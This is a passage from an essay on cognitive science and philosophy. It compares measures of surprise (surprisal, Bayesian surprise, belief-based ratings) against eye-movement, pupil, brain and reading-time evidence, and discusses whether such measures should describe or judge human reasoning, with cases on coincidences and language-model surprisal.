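An improbable event may be a fluke or the first sign of a lasting change. *Dissociable effects of surprise and model update* (O'Reilly, Schüffelgen and colleagues, 2013) used a task that separated these two cases. Seventeen people moved their eyes as fast as they could to a dot that appeared somewhere on a circle. Most dots clustered in one area for 10 to 20 trials, then in another, and changed colour with each move. The remaining quarter were grey and could appear anywhere. Participants knew that a grey dot did not predict where later dots would appear.

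People took longer than usual to reach the dot both when the cluster moved and when the dot was grey. But they looked at the dot for longer only when the cluster had moved, which gave them something to learn. After a grey dot, they took an average of 408 milliseconds to reach the next one, compared with 402 for expected dots in general, so there was no sign that they had learned from it. The time to reach a dot therefore followed surprisal, and the time spent looking at it followed the change in what people predicted.

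With only 17 participants, some of these differences are barely detectable. The delay in reaching grey dots and the longer look at moved clusters than at grey dots reach the usual level of significance only on a one-sided test. Brain scans of the same participants support the distinction between surprisal and updating. Activity in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, was associated with surprisal, while activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, further forward, was associated with updating. O'Reilly and colleagues computed updating from predictions about where dots would appear, so it corresponds to postdictive surprise rather than to Bayesian surprise over hypotheses.

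Some grey dots landed where participants expected a dot, and these didn't slow anyone down, although grey was less common than the current colour. Eye movements therefore depended on how improbable the position was, not on how improbable the position and colour were together. The participants' task was to look at the dot, which seems to be why dots in the same position counted as the same outcome, whatever their colour.

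*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* uses a similar contrast between lasting changes and one-off unusual events. A positive voltage over the centre of the scalp increased after both. This response seems to reflect how improbable an event is, whether or not there is anything to learn from it.

### Pupils

Pupils widen when people are aroused or alert, and researchers often treat this widening as a sign of surprise. The review *Eye pupil signals information gain* describes a card game by Preuschoff and colleagues in which a player bets on which of two cards will be higher and then sees the first. The cards run from 1 to 10 and are equally likely, so every first card has a surprisal of 3.32 bits. If she bet on the first card, a 10 guarantees a win and a 5 leaves her with a 4/9 chance. Her credence in winning was 1/2 before she saw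 the card, so the 10 has a Bayesian surprise of 1 bit and the 5 has 0.009 bits. If her pupils respond differently to the two cards, the card's surprisal can't explain the difference. The review argues that pupils respond to this kind of information gain.

O'Reilly and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern. In their task, pupils widened in response to surprisal early in the trial, but updating was associated with smaller pupils later.

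Colantonio, Bascandziev and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"*, compared the two measures in 94 children aged six to nine. The children saw pairs of spheres and judged which would displace more water when held under the surface. Many children wrongly think that weight matters, so some results contradicted their beliefs. A model estimated from pretest answers how strongly each child believed in each of four rules, based on size, material, mass or guessing, and updated these estimates after each result.

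Among children who predicted each result before seeing it, pupil size had a correlation of 0.07 with Bayesian surprise, which was statistically significant, and 0.03 with surprisal, which was not. Among children who saw the result first and then said what they had expected, neither correlation was significant. Colantonio and colleagues conclude that pupil size may indicate a change of belief when children are actively making predictions.

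Bayesian surprise had a correlation of 0.07 with pupil size, which means it accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation. Colantonio and colleagues report that it predicted pupil size significantly better than surprisal did, with a *z* of 2.98, but a standard test on the rounded correlations gives only about 1.4. On the trials where children were most likely to be learning, the correlation with Bayesian surprise rose to 0.12, which is still small. Pupils also respond to light, viewing distance and mental effort, so a weak relation is not surprising, but it gives little support to either measure.

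The next table sets out which measure best fitted each response.

| Response | Best-fitting measure | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze on video | Bayesian surprise of image patches (surprisal not tested) | Itti and Baldi |
| P300 as a whole | Surprisal | Mars and colleagues |
| P300, front part | Bayesian surprise | Kolossa and colleagues |
| P300, back part | Surprisal | Kolossa and colleagues |
| Response to touch, from 70 ms | Confidence-corrected surprise | Gijsen and colleagues |
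| Time to reach a target | Surprisal | O'Reilly and colleagues |
| Time spent on the target | Change in predictions | O'Reilly and colleagues |
| Children's pupils, after a prediction | Bayesian surprise, very weakly | Colantonio and colleagues |

No measure is the best predictor in every case, as one would expect if the brain computes several quantities and uses them for different things. Several of these tasks, including those of Mars and O'Reilly, also started from equal probabilities, so wherever surprisal did well in them, Bayes factor surprise might have done equally well.

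### Reading times

Reading is the largest test of surprisal, because every word in a text is an outcome with a probability. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, a word takes more effort to process the higher its surprisal in context. Researchers test this by recording how long people's eyes rest on each word. They then check whether surprisal helps predict these times beyond other things that slow readers down, such as the word's length. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) notes that it does in English, where the result has been widely replicated.

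Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy reported in 2013 that reading time varies with the logarithm of a word's probability. A fall in probability from 0.1 to 0.01 would then add as much reading time as a fall from 0.01 to 0.001. Surprisal rises by 3.32 bits both times, so a straight line can relate it to reading time, whereas 1 − p would need a curve.

This is an advantage for surprisal, and it gives additivity some support as a claim about people's reading effort, though not about their feelings. Suppose a reader gives the first half of a long word a probability of 0.1, and the second half a probability of 0.5 once she has seen the first. The surprisal is 3.32 bits for the first half and 1 bit for the second. The whole word has a probability of 0.05, so its surprisal is 4.32 bits, the sum of the two. If reading time rises in a straight line with surprisal, the extra time for the word is also the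 sum of the extra times for its halves.

*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) explains that researchers need both a language model to stand in for the reader and an assumption about how surprisal translates into reading time. In one 2023 study, even the shape of the curve relating surprisal to reading time depended on which model supplied the probabilities.

The linear relationship between surprisal and reading time seems to fail for sentences that mislead the reader. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most people take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell", because the sentence means that the horse *that was raced* past the barn fell. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes a strict test of surprisal on sentences like this. Researchers estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences, then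 use that figure to predict the delay in misleading ones. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, the same figure should work for both, but the surprisal calculated from language models is too low to account for the delay in misleading sentences. The paper tests one possible reason, which is that the models keep more interpretations of a sentence open than readers do.

### Better predictions, worse fit

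Early studies suggested that the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisals predicted reading times. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested five models from the GPT-Neo family and eight from the OPT family on two sets of reading times. In each family, however, the models that predicted text better were consistently worse at predicting how long people took to read it.

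The larger models' surprisals predicted too little reading time for names and too much for words such as modal verbs and conjunctions. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models memorise sequences from their training text. If a minor politician's name appears a thousand times in that text, a model might give his surname a probability of 0.5 after his first name, which is a surprisal of 1 bit. A reader who has never heard of him might give the surname a probability of 0.001, which is a surprisal of about 10 bits.

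In a follow-up, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied model size and the amount of training separately. Most models of a modern size predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), and got worse with further training. Models also needed a certain minimum size to capture people's expectations at all. This helps reconcile the conflicting studies, because improving a weak model can make it more like a reader until it becomes strong, after which further improvement makes it less so.

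Later work has ruled out the explanation that the large models had already seen the test passages. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found the same pattern in models trained on text from which the researchers had carefully removed those passages.

Another explanation is that readers rely on simpler statistics. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues that the best predictors resemble n-gram models, which estimate a word's probability from only the few words before it. It cites earlier findings that a word's frequency often predicts reading time even after researchers control for its surprisal in context, and that frequency may account for much of surprisal's apparent effect. It also cites evidence that adding statistics about single words and word pairs improves predictions more when the language model is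 better, possibly because these statistics supply information that the model's surprisals have lost.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, an October 2026 paper on Chinese, still treats it as established that larger models fit worse for English. It also suggests that the relation may depend on genre, in which case the best model size could differ between collections of texts.

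So the model that best predicts text isn't necessarily the one that best describes a reader's expectations. A large model's probabilities reflect far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A researcher who wants to know what surprises a particular reader needs to model that reader's expectations. Similarly, in the forecaster example, the credence her charts supported was a poor guide to the credence she had.

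An n-gram model can fit reading times well without matching readers' expectations. A rare word may take longer to recognise even when the reader expects it, so a model that gives rare words high surprisals could fit well for that reason alone. Before treating a model as a description of expectations, researchers should check it against other evidence, such as the words people supply when asked to complete a sentence.

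Surprisal theory is hard to refute without an independent check on the probabilities that readers assign to words. Suppose reading a word takes 200 milliseconds plus 10 for each bit of surprisal. If a reader spends 260 milliseconds on a word, a researcher can say that the reader gave it a probability of 1/64, and if the reader spends 300, a probability of 1/1,024. Any time above 200 milliseconds fits some probability. The title of *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) expresses this kind of complaint. Using a language model avoids the problem only if the researcher chooses the model before seeing which one fits the reading times best.

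### Responses and feelings

A word with a surprisal of 6.64 bits has a probability of about 1%, the same as the forecaster's rain. Readers meet such words all the time and spend slightly longer on them, without feeling anything they would call surprise. Most of the variation in reading time occurs where readers feel little or no surprise, though reading time may be an excellent measure of effort.

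Different responses also depend on different measures. In O'Reilly and colleagues' task, the time people took to reach a dot depended on how improbable its position was, and the time they spent looking at it depended on how much they had to learn. These times can't both directly measure a single feeling of surprise. One of them might, or the feeling might depend on both, but we can't determine which from the times alone.

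Researchers could find out by asking participants, on some trials of the same task, to rate their surprise immediately after the dot disappeared. If grey dots and moved clusters got equal ratings when their positions were equally improbable, that would suggest that felt surprise follows surprisal, while higher ratings for moved clusters would suggest that it follows the change in people's predictions. However, asking people to attend to their expectations may change how they respond, as it seems to have done with the children's pupils.

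## Should a measure describe how people reason or how they ought to reason?

Suppose a driver's adaptive cruise control, which slows her car when the car ahead slows, fails without warning. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a paper on applying surprise measures outside the laboratory, mentions a model that predicts how drivers respond to such failures from the mismatch between what they expected and what happened. If the manufacturer's records show a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure but the driver thinks it is 1 in a million, a researcher who wants to predict her reaction should use her estimate, even though it is wrong.

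Some supporters of descriptive measures want to change the formula as well as the credences. Their case has four steps:

1. People want a measure of surprise in order to explain or predict reactions, or to find out what somebody expected.
2. Measures based on probability can do this only for people who meet their demands, such as having coherent credences in all the possible outcomes.
3. Real people don't meet these demands.
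4. Researchers should therefore build the measure on how people actually reason.

Different researchers have supplied different steps of this argument. The work on drivers assumes the first. Ortony and Partridge's brick example supports the second and third, because the man watching television had no credence in a brick. Maguire and colleagues add that probability theory dates only from the seventeenth century, which they take as a hint that it is "not a particularly natural way of thinking". Hsia (2013) states the conclusion most plainly in *Belief and Surprise*, where the aim is to measure surprise "as what it is and not what it ought to be".

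### A personal ruler for surprise

Hsia imagines a hidden lottery machine full of black and white balls. It has drawn a ball and put it back 21,000 times, drawing black 10,424 times and white 10,576 times. A participant has about thirty seconds to judge the ratio of black to white balls, without pen or calculator, and then the host announces the true ratio. Her surprise at "1 to 1" counts as 0 and her surprise at "1,000,000,000 to 1" counts as 10. The participant repeats the test with other ratios and rates her surprise at each from 0 to 10.

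The ratings then serve as a scale for measuring her other surprises. If she gave "51 to 43" a 4, and learning that a certain bird can't fly would surprise her equally, then learning that also gets a 4, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hsia forbids calculation because a participant might otherwise work out Weaver's index and report that instead of her reaction.

The ratio of 51 to 43 shows how far a reaction can be from what the evidence supports. If 51 balls in every 94 were white, 21,000 draws would produce about 11,394 white balls, with a standard deviation of 72. The machine produced 10,576, more than 11 standard deviations below that, and the gap is larger if black is the more common colour. A statistician would find the announcement almost impossible to believe, so a 4 out of 10 looks far too low. Hsia does not see this as an objection, because the ruler is supposed to record her reaction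 whether or not it is sensible.

Hsia also uses surprise to find out what people believe. The conjecture is that an event surprises someone because she believed it would not happen, and that the degree of surprise equals her confidence in that belief:

surprise at E = confidence that E will not happen.

The participant was therefore 0.4 confident that the bird could fly. If a researcher measures confidence only in this way, the equation can never turn out false. To test it, the researcher has to ask people how confident they are before they learn the outcome. Asking afterwards is risky because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more foreseeable than they were. Foster and Keane cite a review concluding that surprising outcomes increase this bias only if people find a coherent explanation for them. A person who has worked out why the bird can't fly may honestly report that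 she half expected it.

Hsia's measure of confidence doesn't follow the rules of probability. Somebody who knows nothing about the Chang family's restaurant wouldn't be surprised if it hired a waiter or waitress next month, or if it didn't, and so has confidence 0 that it will and 0 that it won't. The probabilities of those two outcomes would have to add up to 1.

A standard objection, due to Frank Ramsey, is that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If she used her two zeros as prices, she would give away a ticket worth $1 if the restaurant hires and another worth $1 if it doesn't, and would certainly lose $1. Hsia replies that nobody has to treat everyday decisions as bets against a cunning opponent. This is a fair reply about surprise, since being unsurprised by something doesn't commit anyone to a price.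 But the example doesn't show that she lacks probabilities, because if she gives each outcome a credence of 0.5, the contrast measure is also zero whichever happens. The example therefore counts against surprisal, which gives 1 bit, but not against credences.

### Describing people still takes rules

A list of ratings can describe a person accurately without predicting her next rating. To make predictions, Hsia connects the ratings with belief functions, which let a person commit part of her belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, someone who knows that Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican might commit 0.3 of her belief to his being a pacifist and 0.3 to his not being one, and leave 0.4 uncommitted. Either answer would then surprise her a little (0.3), which Shackle's rules don't allow.

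Belief functions, however, also require that a person be no more confident of a claim than of anything it implies. "Anna's alarm rang" implies "it is not true that the power failed and the alarm stayed silent", so a power cut together with a silent alarm must be at least as surprising as a silent alarm. But in the experiments with Anna's alarm, adding a helpful detail like the power cut lowered people's surprise. The theory was meant to describe people, but it makes the same false prediction as surprisal does for people with coherent credences.

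Hsia does call the theory normative in the sense that a user states some of her beliefs and a program infers what her other beliefs must be. Any descriptive measure that does more than record reactions needs rules of this kind, and people may break them as readily as they break the rules of probability. Step 3 is therefore a problem for both sides. The measure that Maguire and colleagues prefer requires finding an outcome's shortest description, which, taken literally, is more demanding than coherence.

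### Is the formula wrong, or only what goes into it?

Some complaints about probability-based measures are about where the probabilities come from. Chhibber and colleagues object that Shannon surprise doesn't account for what users already believe. In the version they describe, a word's surprise is one divided by its probability in a language model, so the word gets the same score for a specialist and a beginner. Replacing the model's probability with each reader's own would remove the objection without changing the formula. The definitions that Modirshanechi and colleagues collected already use the agent's own beliefs about the world.

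The same goes for much of the evidence that people are bad at probability. Johansen and Osman (2015) write in *Coincidences* that people typically think a party needs well over 100 guests before two of them probably share a birthday, although 57 guests already give a 99% chance. Suppose someone thinks the chance with 57 guests is 20%. A shared birthday then has a surprisal of 2.32 bits for her, compared with 0.01 bits for someone who knows the right answer. We can calculate surprisal from her credence even though it is wrong.

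Surprisal can work even when credences are incoherent, as it did for stories like Anna's when calculated from people's own estimates. Step 2 is therefore too strong. Surprisal needs only one number for each outcome, and that number can help predict surprise even if it is inconsistent with the person's other credences.

Other findings do count against the formula. In the weather experiment, students gave two cases of rain almost the same probability but very different surprise ratings. The probabilities were the students' own, so idealised inputs can't explain the difference. But this result counts only against measures based solely on the outcome's probability, and Bayesian surprise is not one of them.

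The descriptive argument is most persuasive in the case of the brick, because the man had no credence to put into a probability-based measure. A researcher can reconstruct one from what he would have said if asked, but the predictions would then depend mostly on a theory of how people reconstruct expectations.

Foster and Keane retell an example by Adler that is a problem for both views. Two friends are watching American football when a team punts, kicking the ball away to its opponents, on third down, although teams normally wait until fourth. The friend who knows little about football is surprised only after the other explains what has happened. Suppose the novice gave a punt a probability of 0.3 and the expert gave it 0.01. The novice's own credence gives 1.74 bits, which fits her initial lack of surprise. Her later surprise fits the expert's 6.64 bits better, although she never held that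 credence before the kick. She is surprised because she has learned how surprised she should have been, so a descriptive measure can't leave out what people ought to expect.

Step 4 would not follow even if the first three steps were true. If the aim is to predict people's reactions, the most accurate predictor is the best measure, even if it doesn't resemble human reasoning. Researchers can use a language model's surprisals to help predict reading times without assuming that readers work like the model. A measure that matches human reasoning does have a clear advantage if the aim is to understand *why* people are surprised.

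### Evidence that ought to impress

Defenders of normative measures can reject the first step, because predicting reactions is not the only reason to want a measure. Griffiths and Tenenbaum give examples of coincidences that led to discoveries. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that a doctor injured during an autopsy had symptoms like those of the patients in his ward, which helped him develop his theory of contagion. The physicist Jean Perrin argued that molecules are real because very different methods gave similar estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance.

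A chemist who has taught Perrin's results for thirty years may no longer be surprised that they agree, but their agreement is as good a reason to believe in molecules as it was when she first heard of it. A measure of her reaction would be useless as a measure of the evidence. Baras and Na'aman note that Schlesinger and Harker write about what does or doesn't "surprise us", although both use surprise to decide how strongly evidence supports a theory, so they need to know what people are right to be surprised by.

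It is less clear that they need a measure of *surprise*. As in the eclipse example, the updating rule uses only probabilities, and once the chemist has those right, a separate figure for merited surprise adds nothing. On Baras and Na'aman's own account, such a figure could even mislead her, because fitting surprise depends partly on what matters to a person. If Perrin's result had also won her a large bet, it might have merited more surprise from her without being better evidence for molecules.

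The argument from fine-tuning seems to need merited surprise more directly. It starts from the claim that life could not have existed if certain features of the universe had been slightly different. Some philosophers find it very surprising that a universe like ours exists and infer that there are many universes, or a god. If their surprise is only a fact about human psychology, nothing follows about the universe. But Baras and Na'aman think that writers on fine-tuning wrongly equate "surprising" with "calling for explanation". If they are right, the argument needs an account of what calls for explanation, and neither kind of surprise measure provides one.

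A related experiment shows why we need to ask whether a reaction is justified. In *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, Oppenheimer and Monin (2009) found that people thought an event that seemed rare came from a longer sequence than one that seemed more common. Suppose you walk into a casino and see a double six on the first throw you watch. Its probability was 1/36 whether the player had just started or had been throwing all night, so it isn't evidence of how long he has been there. Learning only that he threw a double six *at some point* tonight would be evidence of a long session, because one throw produces a double six 2.8% of the time, while a hundred throws produce at least one 94% of the time.

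Oppenheimer and Monin also found that how rare an event appeared mattered more than how rare it was. A descriptive measure might predict these results perfectly without implying that anyone had made a mistake. Oppenheimer and Monin needed probability theory to call the inference a fallacy. People disagree about whether the argument from fine-tuning to many universes makes the same mistake, and predicting who will find it convincing won't settle that disagreement.

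### Checking models

Statisticians use surprise to check whether a model fits the data, and they don't want the answer to depend on who does the checking. Someone who tested the claim of 51 to 43 balls against the 21,000 draws by rating her own surprise might rate it only 4 out of 10 and keep a hypothesis that fits the data very badly. For this purpose, a tail probability or an S-value is clearly better than a rating.

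Even so, a measure designed to describe people can help with model checking. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), a paper on computer models that infer what people have in mind, notes that surprisal is a common measure of a probabilistic model's quality, but that it penalises a model whenever a person chooses among equally likely actions. Suppose two paths through a maze are equally good and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The surprisal is 1 bit whichever path the person takes, even though nothing is wrong with the model's prediction. The paper therefore also tries a contrast measure, which Macedo and colleagues had used to explain human ratings and which gives zero in this case.

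Maguire and colleagues connect the two kinds of measure in another way. They think surprise signals a breakdown in the model a person is using to judge what is probable. If that is its function, a reaction fails when the person isn't surprised even though their model is broken, or when they are alarmed by a cloud that happens to look like a dog. Their description of what surprise does therefore also gives a way to criticise it, but only for how well it does its job. The cloud may still *merit* surprise in Baras and Na'aman's sense. They count a cloud shaped like a dolphin as fittingly surprising because it is aesthetically striking.

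### Idealisation and theories that fit anything

Defenders of idealised measures can also accept the first step and argue that false assumptions are often useful. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that models of perception and learning commonly treat people as if they believed a probabilistic process produced the events they see. If such a model predicts well, its simplifications do little harm, and if it doesn't, its errors may show how people differ from it. Kolossa and colleagues did something like this when they made their ideal observer less certain and got a better fit to brain recordings.

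This defence works as long as people differ from the ideal only in degree. It is much weaker when the ideal gets the direction wrong, as coherent surprisal does for a helpful detail. The person then isn't doing a rough version of the calculation, at least not with the probabilities the researcher has in mind.

Shogenji, whose measure divides actual by expected inaccuracy, openly gave up trying to predict surprise. In a passage that Baras and Na'aman quote, he says that surprise "resists simple generalization" and that he wants to make typical cases understandable. They complain that this could mean explaining what causes surprise in those cases or what makes it fitting. Their complaint seems right, because if his measure gave a low score to something that surprises everyone, it would be hard to say whether the measure was wrong or the surprise was unfitting.

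Descriptive theories face the opposite danger, that no evidence could count against them. Foster and Keane raise this objection to probability theories, which they say can often be extended ad hoc to fit the results. The same objection applies to explanatory difficulty. Foster and Keane argue that Michael Jackson's death surprised people more than Margaret Thatcher's because it was harder to explain. But Jackson was 50, while Thatcher was 87 and in poor health, so their chances of dying would predict the same order. And a researcher who decides how hard each event was to explain after seeing the surprise ratings can always make the difficulty scores match them.

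Coherent surprisal at least makes a testable prediction, which is that surprise never falls when a detail is added to an outcome. We know it is wrong about Anna's alarm because surprise did fall there. A descriptive theory can be tested in a similar way if researchers fix the difficulty scores in advance or change one thing that should make an event harder to explain. Foster and Keane did the latter with their keywords, so the objection is a reason to run better experiments, not to give up on descriptive theories.

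### My coincidence and yours

Both sides accept that people find their own coincidences more surprising than other people's. They disagree about whether people are wrong to do so.

Earlier studies had found that people weren't very surprised by coincidence stories others had written, apparently because they saw each coincidence as one of many things that could have happened. They seemed to react more strongly to their own. *Judgment of coincidences* (Falk, 1989) examined this "egocentric bias". The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller summarized the result by saying that people find a story more surprising when it happened to them than when the same story happened to someone else. A Center for Inquiry article (1992) repeats the finding and adds, from related work, that superfluous details can make a coincidence seem more surprising.

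Comparing reactions to the same story rules out the explanation that people remember only their most striking coincidences. But one person lived through the coincidence while the others only read about it, so part of the difference in their reactions could come from that rather than from whose story it is.

Diaconis and Mosteller treated the difference as an error and remarked that "we all believe some things that are wrong". As Johansen and Osman describe the supposed error, people underestimate how likely events in their own lives were, which makes those events seem unique, and overestimate how likely the same events are for others.

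Baras and Na'aman reply that this assumes only probability should affect surprise. My coincidences usually matter more to me than yours do, so on their account it is generally fitting for mine to surprise me more, even if the probabilities are equal. Teigen and Keren had briefly suggested something similar, but to explain what people feel, not to defend it.

This reply is hard to reconcile with Johansen and Osman's finding that people judge their own coincidences to be *less likely* as well as more surprising. Caring about an event may justify more surprise, but it can't make the event less probable.

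The lower estimates may still be partly justified, because people can be estimating different things. Johansen and Osman discuss someone who won two lotteries within five months. A newspaper put the odds of her doing so at 1 in a trillion, or 39.9 bits. The odds that *anyone* would do so are about 1 in a million, or 19.9 bits. It is reasonable for the winner to consider her own chances and for a newspaper reader to consider anyone's.

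Birthdays show the same thing on a smaller scale. At a party of 23 people:

| What happens | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Some two guests share a birthday | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Another guest shares my birthday | 0.059 | 4.1 |
| One particular guest shares my birthday | 0.0027 | 8.5 |
| Two particular strangers share a birthday | 0.0027 | 8.5 |

If I match somebody, I may naturally think of the second row, while if two strangers match, I may think of the first. Both figures are correct, so I can be more surprised by my own match without misjudging any probability. I have clearly made a mistake only if I give different answers for the last two rows.

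Both readings could also be partly right. People may judge how likely something was by how surprised they are. If my coincidence surprises me more because it matters to me, and I then conclude that it was less likely, my surprise could be fitting even though my conclusion is wrong.

A harder problem for Baras and Na'aman is that most coincidences people experience are interesting but trivial, as Johansen and Osman note, citing Falk among others. If I sit next to a stranger who shares my birthday and never see him again, it is hard to say what in my life the match affects. Baras and Na'aman could count its neatness as aesthetic significance, but a match between two other people is just as neat. An experiment could compare trivial coincidences with important ones. If the gap between "mine" and "yours" is equally large for both, significance is probably not the reason for it.

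Johansen and Osman offer a third view, that the bias is useful. Someone who pays special attention to patterns involving her own actions is more likely to discover what those actions cause, though she will also notice a few meaningless coincidences. This may explain why people have the bias, but surprise can be useful without being fitting.

A descriptive measure doesn't have to choose among these views, but it must give my coincidence a higher number than yours. Surprisal calculated for two named people doesn't do this, because it is 8.5 bits for every pair.

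### Two questions

The obvious resolution is that descriptive and normative measures answer different questions. She will be more surprised by her coincidence than a stranger will, but whether she ought to be more surprised or equally surprised is a separate question. Baras and Na'aman accept this division. They say an account of fitting surprise would let us assess the reactions that psychologists discover, which requires both kinds of account.

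Under this settlement, a measure may describe how people reason but doesn't have to, which leaves open what counts as evidence for a normative measure. Baras and Na'aman defend theirs by appealing to judgments about lottery winners, leaves and pink elephants, but people's judgments about what merits surprise probably depend heavily on what surprises them. Smith thinks surprise at 92 heads is irrational, however natural it feels. If almost everyone remained astonished after hearing his argument, Baras and Na'aman could count that in their favour, while Smith could call it a stubborn error. Neither side has a rule for deciding when a widespread reaction is evidence about what merits surprise and when it is only a bias. The same difficulty arises with Falk's participants, whose responses can be read either as egocentric bias or as surprise working properly.
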